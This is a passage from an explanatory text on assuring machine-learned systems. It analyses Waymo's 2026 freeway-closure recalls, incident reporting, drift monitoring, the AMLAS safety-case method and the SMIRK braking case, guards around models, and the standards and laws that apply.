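Waymo's problem with closed freeway lanes followed a similar course but was better contained. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones from the adjacent lane.

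Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, described police lights in the distance and said the car "sped up". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased the car before it left the freeway.

The April cars had failed to recognise signs. For May, Waymo considered two possible causes, a failure to recognise the zone and a planner that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. More pictures of cones at night might fix the recognition, but they wouldn't stop a car that recognises the cones from driving between them to avoid a truck. Waymo could have tested whether the planner was at fault by replaying the May recordings with the zone correctly marked and checking whether the cars still entered it.

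Waymo addressed both causes. In its amended recall report, filed with NHTSA on 2 July, it listed better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, and a lower speed whenever a car detects that it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Treating both causes is sensible when the evidence can't separate them, but if the incidents return, engineers can't tell which repair failed.

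The team should also test the lower speed separately, because a car that slows on an open freeway after wrongly flagging possible roadworks could be hit from behind. They should count false alarms per thousand miles before and after the update.

Waymo stopped freeway trips on 19 May and began to resume them on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the update. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, perhaps because service came back gradually. Nobody could have learned much about the repair from the five-week pause, because a driverless fleet that stays off freeways will have no incidents there, however bad its software is.

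The incidents returned in the autumn. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo counted eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. These include the three cars that entered a closed section of a Californian freeway on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned driverless freeway operation on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets.

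| Period | Cars that Waymo reported in closed lanes or zones |
|---|---|
| 11 April to 18 May 2026, before the repair | 13 |
| 1 October to 9 November 2026, after the repair | 11 |

The two periods are almost equally long, but the counts, like the citations, do not show how well the repair worked, because the number of closures that the cars met is not public. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and expanded its Californian service area in August, so its cars may have met far more closures in the autumn. The repair could then have considerably reduced the number of incidents per closure, even though the counts alone suggest that it achieved little. It could also have worked on familiar freeways and failed on new ones. Waymo may also have defined the incidents differently in the two filings.

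The incidents also came in clusters of five, seven and three. If each cluster happened at one closure, the 13 spring cases represent perhaps three closures rather than 13 independent failures. Waymo could limit such clusters by barring the rest of the fleet from a stretch of road as soon as one car enters a closed lane there. This might have kept out six of the seven cars in May.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. The one on closed freeway lanes had no software fix by the end of the month, so the freeway suspension was still the only safeguard. The other, on people directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished installing the software update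 for that problem on 6 November. Rivers reports that each recall appears to cover all 4,488 cars in the fleet, including those with a newer generation of the driving system.

Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with people behind the wheel, which could give California's DMV a proper count of the closures its cars encounter. If the drivers record every closure and whether they had to intervene, 300 closures without an intervention would support a failure rate below 1 in 100. That is a modest standard for a fleet that may encounter several closures a night.

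### What companies have to report

Companies file crash reports with NHTSA under its Standing General Order 2021-01. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing what the company called minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and, according to NHTSA, filed the required report five days later.

Even a few reports can expose a defect in a small fleet. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 258 vehicles when NHTSA investigated their sudden braking, which was leading other drivers to hit them. The agency lists four crashes, three with injuries, and the investigation ended in a recall.

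The order is much less useful for violations without a crash, such as passing a school bus. In its request to Waymo, NHTSA therefore distinguishes incidents that were reportable under the order from those that were not, and asks for video of both. The agency learned of the Atlanta case from the media. A regulator that relies on crash reports will so tend to find this kind of defect late, or through cameras that a school district put on its buses. The reports it does receive can also be incomplete, as NHTSA suspects Tesla's are.

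The same request is a good model for a company's own incident records. It covers the software version, time and place of each incident, when the car requested remote help, and how Waymo first learned of the event. It also includes a video that shows the scene together with the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for others. With that video, an engineer could often tell at once whether the car had failed to detect the bus or had detected it but misjudged it.

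Public databases are less reliable on causes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the June recall, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that attributes the incidents to a failure to recognise closures. Waymo had also named wrong priorities in the planner as a possible cause, which the summary omits. Anyone counting causes from such entries would overestimate how often recognition fails.

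### Monitoring for drift

Waymo found the priority fault because it tracked how often its cars passed school buses and noticed a rise. A team can detect drift in the same way, by recording what is normal, deciding how large a departure should raise an alarm, and checking new data against that limit.

Suppose the factory inspection camera from the earlier example, with its 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, examines 10,000 parts a day, 10 of them defective. It will flag about 109 parts a day. This number varies by chance by about 10 from day to day, so the plant could set an alarm at 140, about three times that variation above the average. If an ageing lamp doubles the false-alarm rate, the camera will flag about 209 parts and set off the alarm the same day.

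The alarm would not reveal a loss of detection. If the detection rate fell from 95% to 50%, the number of flagged parts would drop from about 109 to 105, which is within normal daily variation. The plant can check for this by passing 20 parts with known defects under the camera every morning. At a 95% detection rate the camera will flag about 19 of them, and at 50% about 10. The known parts should include the faintest defects that matter, because a camera can stop detecting those first and still flag deep scratches.

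Keeping a good reference part helps engineers find the cause. If the camera's score for that part has risen, the lamp, lens or camera has changed, and cleaning or replacing it may be enough. If the reference part scores the same as before but new parts score higher, the parts have changed, perhaps because of a new supplier. The engineers then need new training pictures or a decision on whether the new finish is acceptable.

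The meaning of online content can change even when the equipment and the wording stay the same. Suppose a moderation model has learned that a certain word is an insult, and the word becomes the title of a popular song. The model keeps removing posts that contain it, although most are now harmless. A monitor that compares new posts with old ones would show the word becoming more common but couldn't distinguish a popular song from a wave of abuse, so someone who knows the language has to read the posts.

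A weekly check of 1,000 randomly chosen removals can miss such a change. If 5% of removals are normally mistaken, reviewers will find about 50 mistakes. Suppose the song is popular only among speakers of one language, posts in that language make up 50 of the 1,000 removals, and their error rate rises from 5% to 20%. The total would rise to about 57 or 58 mistakes, well within the normal weekly variation. In a separate sample of 200 removals in that language, the number of mistakes would rise from about 10 to 40, far too many to be due to chance.

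Successful appeals may give an earlier warning, since users complain within hours. They are a poor measure of the error rate, because many people whose posts disappear never appeal. While the cause is uncertain, the service can send posts with the word to reviewers instead of removing them automatically. It can then relabel recent examples and retrain the model. Before releasing the new version, it should check that the model still removes posts that use the word as an insult.

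## Building and judging the safety case

A safety case uses requirements, test results and field records to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence and arguments. For example, the claim might be that a robot arm stops before it touches anyone, and the evidence might be the results of 3,000 staged entries into its work area. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim and states the assumptions involved, such as that the staged workers moved like real ones.

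The claim about the arm is too broad for one test, so engineers split it into two claims, that the camera will detect anyone who enters and that the arm will then stop in time. The staged entries support the first claim, and measured stopping distances support the second. If the plant later speeds up the arm, the second claim may fail even though the camera performs as well as before. Splitting the claim shows engineers which evidence a change affects.

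### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. Developers have to support a claim at each stage.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's designers gave it | Descriptions of the system, its operating domain and the component's role |
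| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements on the model capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and test such a model | Data requirements, a log of how the team collected the data, and checks |
| 4. Learning | The team chose and trained the model soundly | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw | Independent tests or mathematical proof |
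| 6. Deployment | The installed system stays safe even when the model errs | Tests of the whole system, a log of expected errors, and monitoring |

The second stage can produce requirements that an unsafe model would still meet. In the guidance's example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it. This becomes a requirement to detect people with at least 93% accuracy, whatever their pose, and to place them within five pixels of their true position. But a model could reach 93% accuracy overall and still miss most children. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying on a single measure, because errors differ in severity. For example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less dangerous than one that reads it as 70 mph.

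At the third stage, the team sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then collects three separate data sets. Developers train models on the first and test candidate models on the second. A different group collects the third, which is used for verification, and looks for realistic cases that might break the model. It hides these from the developers, who could otherwise fix those cases without fixing the general weakness. The team must justify any gap in the data it cannot fill.

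Mathematical proof can replace some tests at the fifth stage, but the property it establishes may have little relevance to real driving. For example, proving that the model's answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 does not show how the model will perform in rain.

The sixth stage deals with the errors that remain. For example, the guidance suggests treating a pedestrian as present if the model detects one in most frames of a series. If a model detects a pedestrian in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, it will detect the pedestrian in at least three out of five frames 94% of the time. But errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent, so developers need evidence about sequences as well as single frames.

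The method covers only the learned component, and mainly models trained once on labelled examples. It takes the system's safety requirements and the acceptable level of risk as given. If those are wrong, a team can complete all six stages and still produce a dangerous system.

### A published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system they had built for a driving simulator, and published the safety case with the code and data. SMIRK uses radar to find objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A learned detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second learned model uses reconstruction error to check whether that part of the image resembles the training data. This second check should keep the car from braking for a traffic cone that the detector has mistaken for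 a pedestrian.

The team limited the operating domain to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Even for this very small domain, the method required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

The simulator offered eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. The final test used a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker, none of whom the developers had used. Engineers from another company ran this test on 208,884 images.

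| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first row are out of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96%. A detection also counts as a false alarm if its box fits a real person badly, and most of the false alarms that remained with the monitor in use were badly fitting boxes around distant children.

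Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its monitor meets every requirement. However, for the last row, the written requirement allows 1% while the table of results allows 3%. At 2.3%, the system meets only the 3% limit. An assessor would have to ask which limit the team had agreed before the test.

The monitor solved the false-alarm problem but made misses within 50 metres almost 18 times as common. Separate results for men, women and children, at all distances, show whom it affected. Each group consisted of about 69,300 images of a single figure.

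| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. Most misses of the boy were beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover. The monitor probably rejected the worker because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it, so one bad image can cause it to miss a person for the rest of the car's approach. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is well within the limit and does not show either problem.

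The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios. SMIRK began braking immediately in all of them but hit the pedestrian in two. In the worse case, the pedestrian was 20 metres away and running towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which left about a second before impact. Braking at 7 m/s² for that second would have slowed the car by 7 m/s, but the recorded impact speed was 15.99 m/s (36 mph). The radar may have reported the pedestrian late, but this can't be determined from the published figures. The run still passed because the test required SMIRK only to begin braking.

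The authors admit several other gaps. Nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, so the only objects the detector could learn to reject were cylinders. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The monitor was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. Industrial partners feared liability and did not want to be named, so the team removed much of the record of who had done what. Outsiders can examine these serious weaknesses only because the team published its work in such detail, which carmakers rarely do.

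### Assuring the model or guarding it

AMLAS aims to justify trust in the model itself. Engineers can instead assume that the model will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler parts that they can assure separately. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour the second approach, though they regard the two as ends of a spectrum.

Their main reason is that testing alone cannot support very strong claims. Airliners must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is about 115,000 years. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another n without failure is about 50%.

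Aircraft engineers rely on their understanding of the design as well as on testing. If they are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. So 10,000 failure-free hours of testing can support the first 100,000 hours of service, and those hours, if also failure-free, can support the next period. Engineers can't examine millions of learned parameters in the same way, so they lack that initial confidence, and the same amount of testing supports far fewer hours of service.

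A guard works best when it needs no learned model. For example, ordinary navigation equipment can check whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back. The laser scanner around a robot arm is another such guard.

Guarding a car is harder because a simple program can check whether a planned path would hit anything only if it has a list of nearby objects, and a learned model usually supplies that list. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such guards can't offer the same assurance. In Tempe, a guard that relied on Uber's own predictions would have calculated, for most of the approach, that the woman would stay out of the car's path. SMIRK has this weakness in two places, since both its detector and its monitor are learned.

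To reduce the dependence, developers can base the guard on a simpler system such as automatic emergency braking, but this mainly prevents forward collisions, and braking hard is not always the right response. They can also use separately trained models with different sensors, though no practical amount of testing can prove that these fail independently. Or they can make the task easier, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

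For most factory machines, a conventional guard is clearly the better investment, and the model then needs only modest assurance. A car on public roads needs both a guard and strong assurance of the model. Online services have the fewest options, because a guard that could reliably recognise a false medical claim would have to solve the same problem as the model it checks. A fixed list of drug doses can check some answers, but only for the drugs on the list.

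### What standards and laws require

Standards and laws tell developers what to document and consider, but they seldom set a number that a model must reach.

| Instrument | What it requires about data and errors | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022), road vehicles | Look for conditions in which a car with no broken parts behaves dangerously, and test them | How much evidence is enough |
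| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Manage data through a life cycle, from requirements to maintenance | How many images or situations to cover |
| UL 4600 (2023), autonomous products | Write a safety case and track indicators of whether its claims still hold | The acceptable level of risk |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), AI and functional safety | Nothing binding; it describes methods and risks | Everything a certifier would need as a pass mark |
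| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Describe, where appropriate, the data and tests behind safety functions that rely on sensors | The quality of the training data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data; declare accuracy; monitor the system after sale | Numerical limits, and drift as a named risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | Report the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and let users appeal | Training data, and the highest acceptable error rate |

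The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a camera model whose parameters stay fixed after training. A manufacturer should settle the question with an assessment body before designing the machine around such a model.

An amendment in force since July 2026 has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Robot makers should check in the amended text how their duties divide between this Act and the Machinery Regulation.

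Many of the systems in the earlier sections fall outside these duties. Cars come under vehicle approval law, and the Act's data requirements apply to them only if the EU adds those requirements to that law. A camera that checks parts for scratches is not normally high-risk unless someone's safety depends on it. Content moderation, news summaries and general chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list, although a chatbot sold as a medical device may qualify as high-risk through medical device law. A tool that detects cheating in school tests is on the list.

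The Digital Services Act partly fills the gap for moderation. The largest platforms must report accuracy separately for each official EU language, which could reveal a model that works well in English and badly in Maltese. Arabic and Amharic are not official EU languages, so the errors that Palestinian and Ethiopian users faced would not appear in those figures.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor therefore still has to make most of the technical judgements even when a system complies with these instruments. The answers below are for the robot-arm camera.

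| Question | Insufficient answer | Sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| What must the system prevent, and how often may it fail? | "The camera is 99% accurate." | "The arm must not touch anyone. The camera may miss 1 entry in 1,000, and a scanner covers the same area." |
| Why are these the right data? | "We took 50,000 photographs." | "Our hazard analysis identified kneeling workers, so we photographed 40 people kneeling, on both shifts." |
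| How good are the labels? | "The labelling team checked its work." | "Two outsiders relabelled 1,000 random photographs without seeing our labels. They found two errors, neither of them a person marked 'empty'." |
| Who ran the final test, and on what? | "The developers held back a fifth of the photographs." | "Another team used workers and weeks that the developers had never seen." |
| Which group does worst? | "Performance is good across the board." | "Kneeling workers: 2 misses in 300. The scanner detected both, and we have set a separate limit for this group." |
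| What else could the model have learned? | "The heat maps look sensible." | "We photographed the same scenes with the lamp on and off, and the detection rate did not change." |
| What does the monitor get wrong? | "It removes 90% of false alarms." | "Here are the misses with and without it, for each type of clothing." |
| What happens when the model fails? | "An operator can intervene." | "The scanner stops the arm. We tested both devices together in steam." |
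| What would make this case invalid? | "We review it every year." | "New overalls, a faster arm or a retrained model. Any of these stops production until we repeat the tests listed here." |

An assessor should also trace one important claim back to the raw results, checking that the limit, the software version and the group of people stay the same throughout. In the SMIRK case, this would have revealed both the changed limit and the construction worker.

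### Whether safety cases reduce harm

The best argument for safety cases comes from aviation. Airliners depend on structured assurance because nobody could test them long enough to show that they are safe, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider airliners' safety record a justification for this approach. But aviation also has compulsory incident reporting, independent investigators and a regulator that can ground a fleet, so we can't tell from the record how much the assurance arguments contribute. The same regime approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby list that software among failures in which parts can work as specified but interact dangerously.

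Critics reply that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed dangers they should have found. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

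Neither side can easily get decisive evidence, because regulators that require safety cases usually require them of a whole industry, which leaves no comparison group. The Nimrod inquiry is strong evidence that a bad safety case can fail to prevent a disaster, but it can't show how many disasters good ones have prevented. The critics' point about motivation is persuasive, though it is at least as much an argument for independent assessors as against safety cases.

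The indicators that UL 4600 requires offer a partial remedy, because they can show that a safety case is wrong while the system is in use. If a car's safety case claims that it will not hit pedestrians, for example, the maker can count how often it comes within a metre of one. Frequent breaches show, before anyone is hurt, that the system or the argument is flawed. Waymo similarly counted how often its cars illegally passed school buses, which led its engineers to the priority fault, but it kept the cars in service on school mornings while the violations continued. A company therefore needs to set a limit for each indicator and agree on a response, such as suspending the service, before it knows what a suspension will cost.
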